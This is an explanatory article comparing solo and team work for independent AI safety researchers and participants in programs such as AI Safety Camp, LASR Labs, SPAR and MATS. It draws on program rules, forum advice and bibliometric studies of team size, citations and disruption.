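# Working alone or in a team: the choice for independent AI safety researchers and program participants

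## How do independent researchers and training programs organize their work?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies, universities and government institutes employ many of the people who do it. Others work for a time without an employer, living on a grant or savings and choosing their own questions. Some training programs, lasting a few weeks to a few months, give newcomers their first research project. Independent researchers have to decide whether to work alone, with an adviser or with other people, while training programs make that decision for their participants.

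Independent researchers can have several collaborators, though people often use "independent" and "solo" as if they meant the same thing. An independent researcher is someone whose research no employer or university directs, and a solo project is one that a single person carries out. A doctoral student at a large university can spend a year working alone on a thesis. Robert Kralisch, who helps run the online program AI Safety Camp, has lived on a research grant and worked with other independent researchers. The camp grew out of the difficulty of finding people to work beside. Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had been studying AI safety on her own, went to a conference in November 2017 to look for what she called a "multiplayer solution" to that problem.

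Some researchers work alone with nobody to consult. Others do a solo project with a mentor, an experienced researcher who gives advice for perhaps an hour or a few hours a week and leaves most of the work to the participant. Two people can also work as a pair, sharing a project as equals. Larger teams often have a project lead, who proposes the project, picks the members and guides the work. Unlike most mentors, the lead is a member of the team and does research with the others.

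### How four programs staff their projects

Four programs cover most of this range. AI Safety Camp builds teams around project leads. LASR Labs, in London, puts every participant in a team under a supervisor. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and lets each mentor decide how many people to take. MATS, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London, is divided into streams, groups of fellows and mentors with a shared research agenda, and lets each stream decide whether fellows work alone or in teams. A fifth, ARENA, is a weeks-long bootcamp that teaches the technical skills of AI safety research through set exercises and ends with a short capstone project.

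| Program and round | Dates in 2026 | Time | Who forms the group | People on a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | January to April, online | about 10 hours a week | the project lead | normally 3–5, lead included |
| LASR Labs, summer | 20 July to 16 October, London | full-time | program staff | 3–4, plus a supervisor |
| SPAR, spring | 16 February to 16 May, remote | 5–20 hours a week | the mentor | the mentor's choice |
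| MATS, summer | June to August, Berkeley and London | full-time | varies by stream | one or more |

Newcomers to AI Safety Camp apply to join a particular project, after the project leads have applied with their ideas. For the eleventh edition, leads had until 28 September 2025 to submit an idea and three more weeks to revise it using the organizers' comments. A year of doctoral study or an earlier training program was enough experience to qualify. The organizers judged the revised plans on criteria including whether a remote team could finish the project in three months and whether it might speed up AI capabilities more than safety. They then published the accepted plans. The leads reviewed applications and chose their own team members before Christmas. The camp listed 27 public projects for that edition, and in early 2026 it was raising money for a twelfth.

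LASR Labs selects participants before it assigns projects. They spend "week 0" studying and criticizing a handful of possible projects, then state their preferences, and staff match them into teams. Each team has the remaining twelve weeks to write and submit a paper.

SPAR lets mentors choose the size of their teams. It asks them to supervise for two to ten hours a week and to scope the project for a team size they are "comfortable supervising", and they may turn down every applicant. In earlier guidance, SPAR stated explicitly that a project could have a single mentee and that there was no strict upper limit. For the fall 2025 round, SPAR (2025) expected to accept over 200 mentees for more than 80 projects, an average of about two and a half per project. That could mean mostly teams of two or three, or many solo projects and a few large teams.

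MATS uses "independent" in another sense, to describe who owns a project rather than whether the fellow works alone. It tells applicants that each fellow works on an "independent research project" with input from a mentor, and may collaborate with other fellows depending on the stream.

Practices vary considerably between streams. The largest, the "megastream," pools mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations. Dozens of researchers pitch projects in the first week, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and from week two each project has a primary mentor and sometimes co-mentors. Fellows in this stream meet weekly with their mentors and collaborators, and on some projects they also hold short daily meetings among themselves. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, each fellow has an individual mentor and typically spends about a quarter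 of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, by default meets each fellow alone for an hour a week and also holds a two-hour group meeting. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), meets his fellows as a group for an hour a week. Fellows who meet as a group don't necessarily share a project, since they may be discussing separate ones.

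Among fourteen papers that MATS lists for its winter 2024 fellows, seven credit one fellow and seven credit two to five. Papers that credit one fellow can still have several authors. One of them, on using interpretability to prove guarantees about a model's performance, has eight.

### Why fellows per mentor is not a team size

The ninth AI Safety Camp, in early 2024, had 130 participants on 26 projects (AI Safety Camp, 2024). That is an average of five per project, at the top of the three-to-five range that the camp's proposal template gives as normal. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Judging by these ratios, participants seem to work in teams at the camp and individually at MATS.

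The second figure can't support that conclusion because it is the ratio of fellows to mentors, not fellows to projects. The ratio would be 1.2 whether all 120 fellows worked alone or formed 40 teams of three with two or three mentors each. A mentor may also supervise three fellows on three unrelated projects, so a program with a ratio of three could still consist of people working separately. In winter 2024 MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, a little over three to one, and half of the papers in the sample above credit only one of those fellows. The fall from three to just over one means that MATS had more mentors per fellow. Measuring the size of its teams would require a count of projects, which the camp provides.

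### How AI Safety Camp moved from group choice to project leads

In AI Safety Camp's first format, participants chose the projects. Applicants listed topics that interested them, then formed teams around the most popular ones in a series of calls held by the organizers. Five teams met in Gran Canaria in April 2018. The organizers accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left applicants unsure of their place. One team of five split in two because its topic was too small, and Linsefors recommended a limit of four people per team for later camps. The fifth camp, in 2021, was still bringing new collaborators together to discuss and decide on a proposal.

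For its 2022 edition, AI Safety Camp offered open problems proposed by established researchers, including John Wentworth and Beth Barnes, who would also supervise the work. For 2023, it replaced these supervisors with "research leads," who each brought a project that the organizers had already approved. The later title "project lead" describes much the same job. Under the rules for the ninth edition, which the organizers set out in *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, the lead did project work like everyone else and decided on a new course when the plan failed. A team coordinator, who could be the same person, scheduled meetings and checked on tasks.

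The change was probably meant to stop groups of beginners from choosing bad projects. *AI Safety Research Camp*, the AI Safety Camp founders' proposal of February 2018, had already called the selection of good research questions one of the main potential points of failure. A new group has to find a question that is worth answering, can be answered within a few months, and gives several people something to work on at once. Its members have to choose before they have much research taste, meaning judgment about which problems and experiments are worth the effort, and deciding by popularity doesn't supply that judgment.

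This is an inference, and it only partly matches the organizers' published reasons. When AI Safety Camp explained the format in December 2023, it mentioned helping leads to "carefully consider and scope" their projects. The organizers also wrote that team applications had taken more time than any other part of running the camp, since reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a specialized project, whereas leads usually knew whom they wanted. Another reason they gave was that they no longer had to compete with other programs for mentors.

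The difficulty of recruiting senior researchers explains the camp's second change of format, from mentors to project leads, better than it explains the first. The difficulty was there from the beginning. If the organizers of the first camp waited until the topics were settled, advisers might not answer in time, but if they wrote earlier, they approached people who turned out to specialize in something else. Building the format around well-known mentors removed this guesswork, but the camp still had to recruit the mentors. In the discussion that followed the camp's January 2024 appeal for funds, Linsefors defended the use of project leads. She argued that planning and leading one project is much easier than providing general mentorship, so the camp could draw on a far larger pool of people. The organizers required leads to take an active part in the work, which she thought largely made up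 for their having less experience than mentors elsewhere.

Opinions differed on the quality of the camp's projects. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the 2023 camp for the grantmaker Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in the same discussion that he was unexcited by almost all of the research directions and thought the leads were markedly weaker than in past years. A former participant who had donated €5,000 thought the 2024 projects were no worse on average than those in his own edition, when established mentors had proposed them, but he said he had looked at them only briefly. Habryka had looked more closely, though his verdict also reflected one evaluator's taste. The quality of a project now depends heavily on one person's idea and on how strictly the organizers screen it.

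### Why the programs use teams

The founders of AI Safety Camp gave scarce mentor time as a reason for using teams from the start. They wanted to relieve the shortage of experts "available to train or organize aspiring researchers." They planned for about 20 participants in teams of three to five, with one adviser per team. That takes four to seven advisers, whereas individual supervision could take twenty. They asked each adviser for only a session or two at the beginning and a similar effort at the end. Teams let a few experts serve many newcomers, which is a reason to use them even if each newcomer would learn just as much alone. SPAR makes a related offer to mentors, who "expand their capacity" by taking on mentees, but a mentor can do that with one mentee or with six.

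One reason to work in a team is that members' complementary skills can improve the output. The first AI Safety Camp did not expect every participant to have research experience or to know every relevant fact; according to Linsefors, team members were meant to "help each other, and lift each other up." Some projects need a division of labor. AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition included a new video channel about AI risk, on which each member would write scripts and probably specialize in editing, filming or another part of production. For research, though, the founders conceded that their format favored incremental projects over new approaches, because work that several people can do in parallel within a short time tends to extend existing papers. They accepted this because they were trying to produce researchers as well as results.

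LASR Labs lists "group accountability" among the reasons to prefer it to other programs. It doesn't explain how this works, but presumably people are less likely to put off work when teammates are waiting for it. That would increase output and help a program that wants every project to end in a paper. The camp's organizers instead describe the stipends they pay, when they have the money, as a "commitment device." They also warn that before promoting a project, they need to know that its lead "will not let your team down." A lead who quits may disrupt the work of four other people, whereas abandoning a solo project wastes only one place in a program.

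The programs also hope that collaborations will outlast them. AI Safety Camp describes itself as partly an "incubator" in which experienced researchers form new working relationships. It encourages teams that get on well to continue, but advises members not to promise anything beyond the official end when they start. SPAR tells prospective mentors that many past mentors invited mentees back for further projects or hired them. A program could favor teams for the sake of later work and careers even if teams were no more productive during the three months.

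MATS doesn't require teams and gives no general argument for them. It may be able to leave the choice to the streams because it has almost as many mentors as fellows, and so has little need to group people just to share out supervision. This is again an inference. The megastream has plenty of mentors and still runs shared projects, so mentor supply can't be the only factor.

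## What does a researcher lose and gain by working alone?

Many newcomers plan to write their first paper alone, either before applying to any program or after a rejection from a selective one such as MATS. A facilitator of the technical AI safety course at BlueDot, which trains newcomers, met enough people with this plan to post a warning in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The facilitator thought they were very unlikely to succeed and told them to join a team at SPAR or another part-time program instead.

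### How isolation slows a project

Someone working alone may hear no criticism until a friend or a conference reviewer reads a draft. By then, several months of experiments may rest on a mistake made in the first month. The facilitator points out that in a program, a mentor discusses the work every week and teammates talk daily, so someone can notice early that an idea is already published or can't work. In *How to win a best paper award*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini similarly says that collaborators catch mistakes before outsiders do and push back on bad ideas. A chatbot can be a poor replacement for them. In *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, an independent researcher whose paper with one collaborator was accepted in 2026 recalls losing significant time because language models had reinforced flawed premises.

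A poor choice of problem can waste the whole project, and beginners rarely have the research taste to choose well. A mentor can suggest a problem. Slow progress also gives larger groups time to get the same results first. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that similar experiments at Google or OpenAI can make a project outdated within weeks. It recommends one- or two-month projects that senior researchers or the community have approved.

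A paper may also need engineering, theory, experimental design and clear writing, and few beginners can do all of these well. A team can give each task to the member who does it best. A solo researcher has to stop and learn the missing skill, or choose a project that doesn't need it.

Researchers who work alone tend to develop research taste slowly. Much of it is tacit, such as knowing which uncertainty to resolve first or noticing what is missing from a result. They learn this mainly from how their own projects turn out, and they may finish only two or three a year. An experienced mentor has watched many more projects succeed and fail, and can explain a judgment while the researcher is still facing the decision.

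Researchers tend to lose motivation when a project gets stuck. A solo researcher has nobody to ask for help and nobody waiting for the result, so it is easy to abandon the work. Teammates can work on the obstacle together, and in a weekly call they commit to what they will finish before the next one.

The facilitator still recommends working alone to study ARENA's exercises, replicate published papers, and do research projects of one or two weeks at most. These avoid most of the problems above. A replication has a known result to compare against, so the researcher gets feedback without a mentor, and a two-week project can't waste much time if the question was bad. The facilitator thinks the disadvantages begin once a solo project runs longer than a month.

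*The leaky AI safety pipeline* disagrees with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose guide many newcomers follow, about short projects. Nanda recommends sprints of one or two weeks, after which the default is to switch to something else. The paper's author, an independent researcher, had already been dropping projects whenever they became difficult, and made a real contribution only after committing to one problem. Both pieces of advice could be right for different people, and researchers working alone have to judge for themselves which they need. A beginner who has never finished anything needs practice at finishing, while someone with several abandoned projects may need to stay with one.

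### How much work is a first paper?

The facilitator estimated that for a typical four-author paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, three authors each work 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months, and a senior scientist adds 2 to 5 hours a week. The facilitator also estimated that one person would need about six months of full-time work to do the same.

The four team members together work 47 to 65 hours a week, or roughly 810 to 1,130 hours over four months (about 17.3 weeks). One person working 40 hours a week would need between 4.7 and 6.5 months to put in the same hours. Someone with only 15 to 20 hours a week to spare would need just over a year alone. In the team, they would contribute 260 to 350 hours over the four months.

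However, the sum counts meeting hours as research hours. If all four people meet for one hour a week, that takes about 70 person-hours, or 6 to 9% of the total. Dividing up tasks, merging code and settling disagreements take additional time. A solo author avoids this coordination and would need somewhat fewer hours than estimated.

The sum also makes working alone look easier than it is by treating everyone's hours as interchangeable. The senior scientist contributes only 35 to 87 hours, but that advice may determine whether the project addresses a sensible question, and a beginner can't replace it by working 87 hours longer. Similarly, a teammate may be able to fix in an afternoon a bug that would take someone else a week.

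The inputs are the facilitator's own guesses, and a solo author doesn't have to attempt a paper designed for four people. But even a modest paper can take a long time. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* describes its author's project, which took two weeks to check that the idea was possible, four months to build and evaluate, and four more to write up. The result was a workshop paper that the author called neither radical nor paradigm-shifting.

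### What author lists show about solo papers

The facilitator also noted that very few papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 had one or two authors and most had four or more, and so called writing a machine-learning paper a team sport. Similarly, 99% of recent papers at the top three conferences on language processing have at least two authors, according to *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026).

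But solo papers could be rare at NeurIPS simply because few people submit them. A solo author's chance of acceptance depends on both numbers:

solo acceptance rate = overall acceptance rate × (solo share of accepted papers ÷ solo share of submissions)

Public lists can't show whether NeurIPS accepts solo papers less often than others, because Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* includes only 251 rejected papers, out of more than 16,000 submissions that were not accepted. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Suppose that 2% of the accepted papers had a single author. If 2% of submissions did too, solo papers were accepted at the same rate as the rest. If 6% of submissions did, only about 8% of solo papers were accepted.

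ICLR, another leading conference, makes its rejected papers public, so they are easier to compare with accepted ones. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) gives an average of 5.01 authors for papers that ICLR accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance, and 4.46 for rejected papers. The median is four in both groups. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found a similar gap, with averages of 4.80 and 4.27. It also found that 80% of accepted papers had an author who had already published at ICLR or ranked among the top computer scientists, compared with 60% of rejected papers. A larger team is more likely to include such a person, so experience could explain some or all of the gap.

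More recent figures from ICLR also suggest that experience matters. About a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Only about 15% of the papers in this group had a single author, so having teammates evidently didn't make up for having no experienced author. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to one paper of this kind, which gives newcomers another reason to find an experienced co-author.

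A long author list doesn't prove that everyone on it shared the work equally, and some four-author papers may be mostly one person's work. The average number of authors on a NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, partly because researchers now give authorship for a wider range of contributions, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

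Solo papers can succeed at the highest level. Steve Hanneke, an established learning theorist, is the only author of a paper on active learning that the site papers.cool lists among the 77 oral presentations at NeurIPS 2025. Solo work is also becoming more common. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) found that the single-author share of new papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Those papers haven't necessarily passed peer review, so the increase shows that more people are attempting solo papers but doesn't show whether more are succeeding.

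### Why independent research is hard to learn independently

In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a puzzle about who should work alone. Independent researchers have to set an agenda, keep themselves working, and find and correct their own errors, which people usually learn to do under supervision in a doctoral program or an industry team. Institutions would often like to hire people who can already do this well, and people who can't will probably produce weak research alone. It seems to follow that hardly anybody should do independent research.

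Hobbhahn thinks capable people can have good reasons to work independently. Institutions may have no vacancies or no group working on their topic, and some people want part-time work or need to live in a particular place. Others mainly want to learn, and for them a period of independent study can succeed without producing anything new. Hobbhahn advises people to decide whether they are attempting research or training, since many who ask about independent research turn out to want training.

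These answers work best for people who have already had some supervision. Hobbhahn was a doctoral student who had done AI safety research on the side for about a year, so his good experience is weak evidence about how a beginner would do. He names master's and doctoral students as the most obvious candidates for short independent projects.

Hobbhahn expects results to vary widely. In his description, a researcher usually wins a grant with a plausible proposal, meets unexpected obstacles, and narrows the question twice. When the money runs out, the researcher publishes an unfinished write-up and moves on, dissatisfied. A supervisor might have prevented this by questioning the scope at the start. For researchers without one, Hobbhahn suggests writing two or three pages that set out the goal and the concrete steps, and sending them to more experienced people before starting. He also suggests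 promising from the outset to publish an answer, even if it is that nothing worked.

### The case for working alone

The main attraction of working alone is choosing one's own research question. John Wentworth, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, reports setting his own agenda while earning about $90,000 a year from grants. Each application took him about a day, and the decision usually came within a month. He studies the theory of agency, roughly what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Hobbhahn cites him as a model for people whose agenda no institution shares. Wentworth later supervised many participants at MATS, Hobbhahn notes, so an unusual agenda that starts with one person can later attract a group.

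Working alone also makes it easier to switch projects, because a team has to persuade its members to drop the old one first. One reader of Hobbhahn's advice replied that independent researchers can switch without justifying themselves to anyone, and so can try more projects before settling on a good one.

Working alone also frees a researcher from a group's expectations. A part-time independent researcher wrote on LessWrong about staying outside the mainstream AI safety community because joining might mean drifting toward whatever topic was fashionable, or hesitating to criticize an institution that could affect future funding. The writer gave no example of this happening. A commenter replied that every field pulls people toward its mainstream, and suggested setting aside an hour a month, or two hours a quarter, to reconsider one's approach.

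In another online discussion, someone remarked that most people in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) are believed to do worse research outside an organization. A commenter disagreed, saying that most of the best work seemed to come from independents and very small organizations, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which the commenter likened to teams of three or four. The commenter thought that large labs had drawn many alignment researchers into making AI more capable, and that academic groups had led others to chase prestige. Someone in the thread also mentioned a promising researcher who had joined a lab and was writing a document to persuade colleagues which research mattered, instead of continuing the original work.

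That is an informed impression supported by one case, and the commenter conceded that many independents fail to find traction, while organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire. Independent work could therefore produce both the best results and many failures. A funder who can support a hundred people may accept those odds more easily than a person with six months of savings. The claim also depends on counting much of the labs' output as harmful, which is a judgment about what research is good for. A group of three or four is a team, so the examples are better evidence for working in small groups outside large institutions than for working alone.

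Solo researchers may also have less freedom than they appear to. An independent researcher who had left a job to retrain observed that people who find it hard to work without feedback tend to move toward experiments that need few resources and are quick to check, especially in interpretability. Theorists with unfashionable ideas benefit most from independence, but they also get the fewest outside signs of progress. This makes funding difficult too, because, as one LessWrong commenter noted, grantmakers can't easily tell whom to support if nobody can recognize good work for years.

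### Does public discussion make solo work collective?

The same commenter thought that forums already solve part of the problem. On LessWrong, people can share ideas long before they are ready for a journal, and readers can respond within days. Calls, private messages and long comment threads had helped the commenter find criticisms sooner than they would have alone. The summary *How to get into independent research on alignment* quotes Wentworth as calling public discussion a "necessary step" toward giving a young field a shared framework.

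The commenter had described Albert Einstein as working largely alone. Someone replied that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200, and that the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had helped him with general relativity. The commenter agreed that so many letters suggested a lot of written collaboration, although nobody knew how many were about physics. The commenter also recalled, from watching theoretical neuroscience advance, that fully engaged conversations between experts with different views were rare and often critical to progress.

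Posting an idea doesn't guarantee such a conversation. Another participant pointed out that people working alone tend to invent their own vocabulary, so others may not recognize that they are discussing the same thing. The people best able to help also have the least time to read. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* favors submitting to a workshop instead, where reviewers give detailed technical comments even on papers they reject. It calls peer review "basically free mentorship." But the reviews arrive after the work is done, so they can improve the next project more than the current one.

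### Ways to avoid isolation without joining a team

A regular call with one other person is probably the easiest remedy. The same author estimates that explaining one's thinking to an invested collaborator provides about 80% of the calibration that a mentor would. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because explaining an argument exposes gaps that the researcher had stopped noticing. A peer may share a beginner's blind spots, though, and is less likely to know that an approach failed years ago. The author therefore still recommends getting strategic advice from someone senior, even from another field. Hobbhahn suggests arrangements as light as a short monthly call.

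Shared offices offer more company. At Pivotal Research, a nine-week program in London, fellows work on a research project in the same building as about 25 peers studying related problems. Each fellow meets weekly with an outside mentor and separately with a research manager, who helps with scope and obstacles. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, is another option for people with unusual agendas. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, its new Research Affiliates work autonomously, including on agendas outside the center's current focus.

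A newcomer can also write directly to a possible mentor. One commenter suggested looking for a good academic supervisor outside AI safety whose methods would be useful, since the field has too few of its own.

The BlueDot facilitator thinks having a mentor but no team is, on average, worse than a fellowship. One to three hours of advice a week can improve the choice of problem and catch mistakes, but the newcomer does nearly all the work, may lack important skills, and has no teammates or deadline to keep the project moving. A place in a team isn't always available, though. The facilitator calls SPAR the default option and estimates that it accepts about 20% of people who apply to three to five projects. A program like Pivotal provides a deadline and people to talk to, but a fellow there may still have to run every experiment alone.

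## Do teams produce more research, or better research?

Suppose three people can either write three papers a year together or write one each alone. Publication lists usually give every author full credit for a paper, so each team member would list three papers and each solo researcher would list one. If meetings and disagreements cut the team's output to two papers, each member would still list twice as many as a solo researcher, even though the team wrote a third fewer papers than three people working alone.

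Fractional counting avoids this by dividing each paper among its authors:

fractional count = the sum, over all of a person's papers, of 1 ÷ the number of authors

Each member of the three-paper team then gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as someone working alone. Members of the two-paper team get 2/3.

*The impact of research collaboration on scientific productivity* (Lee and Bozeman, 2005) compared full and fractional counts of journal papers by 443 scientists at university research centers in the United States. By full count, scientists with more collaborators published more, even after allowing for age, rank, grants and other differences. By fractional count, the number of collaborators no longer predicted productivity. Collaboration may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect, but most of the apparent advantage came from counting the same papers several times.

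Fractional counting also has a weakness, because it treats all papers as equally good. People often collaborate to write a better paper than any of them could write alone, and a fractional count reflects the drop in papers per person but misses the improvement in quality.

Bikard, Murray and Gans (2013), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, also measured quality, using citations. They followed 661 scientists at MIT from 1976 to 2006 and compared each scientist's solo and joint work. Papers with a coauthor received over 60% more citations on average. Unlike Lee and Bozeman, they found more papers per author among people who collaborated, up to four coauthors.

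Scientists who worked with someone from another department wrote better papers, and lost less output, than those who collaborated within their own department. Working with a more senior colleague brought the smallest gain in quality and the largest loss of output, which Bikard and colleagues interpret as free-riding. In the laboratory research they review, groups lose time and ideas because people interrupt each other's trains of thought, keep quiet for fear of being judged, and look for consensus too early. In one experiment, groups avoided many of these losses when members worked separately first and then together.

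### Do larger teams do better or more original work?

Bikard and colleagues cite a much larger 2007 study by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, which covered 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, papers with two or more authors received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Team papers were also 6.3 times more likely than solo papers to reach 1,000 citations. A team has more people who may cite their own work, but removing self-citations reduced the advantage by only 5 to 10%.

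In the 1990s, papers with exactly two authors received on average 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, which is fewer than two average solo papers would have received together. Collaborating therefore brings a pair more citations for their time only if the joint paper takes each of them less than 87% of the time a solo paper would. Two people who divide the work well should manage that easily, but a pair who both work on everything may not.

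Citations show how much attention a paper received, but not whether it opened a new direction or improved on an existing one. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in 2019, tried to separate the two using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index, which looks at what later papers cite:

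disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it built on. A paper scores 0.25 if ten later papers cite only that paper, five cite it along with its references, and five cite only its references.

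Wu, Wang and Evans found in their 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, that larger teams produced less disruptive work. Solo papers were 72% more likely than papers by five people to be among the most disruptive 5%. Part of this gap arises because different scientists do different kinds of work, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same scientist's papers across team sizes and controlled for the papers' content.

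Two details limit how far this finding applies to AI safety. Computing was one of the few fields that didn't follow the pattern, though the software projects did. This is possibly because the database covered only journals, and computer scientists, like AI safety researchers, publish mainly at conferences. Also, small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need to stick to a funded proposal, could explain this. An independent researcher living on a grant may face similar pressure.

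Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, dispute this finding and argue that it comes from the way the index works. Larger teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite something on the list. That lowers the score even if the work is just as original. When they randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were as short as those of solo papers, disruption rose with team size. Their own measure, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results, also rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

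Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. One of them, Lingfei Wu, had led the 2019 study. They object that the new measure gives an obscure reference as much weight as the paper's main inspiration. Their example is a Nobel Prize-winning physics paper from 1995, which repeated in sodium what another group had just achieved in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new measure. Across 9.4 million articles, they found that teams were more likely than solo authors to build strongly on earlier work, even among papers with equally long reference lists.

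That answers only part of the challenge, because it doesn't show that solo authors more often do highly disruptive work. In an earlier defense, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) did report that disruption falls with team size after allowing for reference length. They also warned that counting only five years of citations can hide the pattern, because small teams' contributions may take a decade or more to be noticed. But Huang and Xie found their reversal using citation periods from two to thirty years. Until someone settles which measure is right, a newcomer has little reason to work alone in the hope of being more original.

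### Why these studies can't predict how a beginner will do

The studies compare only published papers. They leave out abandoned solo projects and teams that broke up before publishing, which are probably the main risks for a beginner. Teams may also have more money than solo authors or include a well-known senior member, and a promising idea attracts collaborators. Any of these could bring citations even if working together added nothing.

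Comparing scientists with themselves removes differences between people, but not between their projects. A professor may work on ambitious ideas with others and on small ones alone. The MIT scientists were also faculty members who knew how to choose a question and finish a paper, and could probably pick good collaborators, while a beginner may join strangers who have no more experience. The results could therefore underestimate the value of a team for someone who would finish nothing alone, or overestimate it for someone whose teammates quit.

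### What is known about AI Safety Camp's teams

Evidence from AI safety is more relevant but much thinner. In January 2024, the consultancy Arb Research published an assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts nearly all its participants in teams. Arb surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 replied, about 10% of the total. It also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps.

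Of those 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, leaving eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to starting alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

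Some of the working relationships lasted. The median respondent had been in contact with five other participants since the camp, and two respondents had started new AI safety collaborations with people they met there. Most comments were positive, and the few complaints were about how well projects had gone and how teams were organized.

AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned Arb's assessment, and the camp says Arb grew out of conversations held there. Arb discloses the commission in the report and names one of its co-founders among the camp's alumni. It is also fairly cautious. It discounts the survey because people with strong opinions are more likely to reply, and it doesn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

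A more basic limitation is that the sample isn't compared with people who worked alone. Everyone in it had applied to the camp, so some of the 21 would probably have published anyway. If 15 of 101 similar people had published after three months of solo work with a mentor, the teams would account for only six of the 21, but if two had, the teams would account for 19. Even a comparison with rejected applicants would measure the effect of the whole camp, including its deadlines and advice. To isolate the effect of teams, a program would have to randomly assign similar participants to solo or team projects and follow both groups for a few years.

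Comparing programs has the same problem. One former participant, commenting on AI Safety Camp's appeal for funds, thought its projects were weaker than those at MATS, where many fellows have their own projects. But they noted that the camp's participants were more junior, and guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS.

The research may not have been the camp's main benefit. In early 2022, an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of its participants and mentors. The interviewer had expected the research to account for about a quarter of the camp's value, but afterwards put it at 15%. The largest share, 35%, went to participants finding out whether the work suited them, followed by 30% for having something to show employers. These percentages are one person's impressions, but participants consistently said that the camp was short, that they hadn't aimed very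 high, and that they had often learned more about themselves than about AI. They liked working in groups and found it motivating. Mentors mattered less than the interviewer had expected, since few had time to do more than give occasional advice and proofread the final report.

AI Safety Camp's 2025 edition received 405 applications for 32 projects. Its list of results shows how differently the teams worked. Four people studied how language models use punctuation and submitted a paper to a major AI conference. Another four spent about six weeks testing ways to detect deception inside a model, submitted the results to a workshop, and used the remaining time for further experiments. Abram Demski gave his four team members weekly lectures and individual meetings. They helped him revise a paper, and two became coauthors.

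Some of these teams were closer to groups of solo researchers. The American half of one interpretability team mainly did individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. A project on how models handle numerical data listed 23 people, far more than the camp's usual three to five, and reported only intermediate results. A list of outputs can't show whether they would have achieved more working separately.

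The 2026 edition ended in April with presentations at an online conference. It is too early to repeat Arb's exercise for these participants because publications and career changes can take years to appear. Arb deliberately chose camps that had ended long enough ago for such results to be visible.

### Can AI tools replace a teammate?

Most of this evidence predates AI systems that can do much of the work of research. A beginner who once needed a teammate to write code can now ask a coding agent. Alsudais found that the share of new preprints with a single author has risen sharply since 2024. That would fit with AI doing some of the work coauthors used to do, though there could be other reasons.

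*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that randomly assigned professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day developing a solution to a real problem in their own business unit, and independent evaluators judged the results. In the published version, which covers 791 people, individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. AI also helped technical staff propose more commercially sensible ideas and commercial staff propose more technically sound ones.

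Teams can use AI too, so the more useful comparison is between one person with AI and a pair with AI. Orrell's *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* reports, from the 2025 working paper, that AI raised solution quality by 0.37 standard deviations for individuals and 0.39 for teams. If both figures are measured against people working alone without AI, a second person added only 0.02 standard deviations once AI was available.

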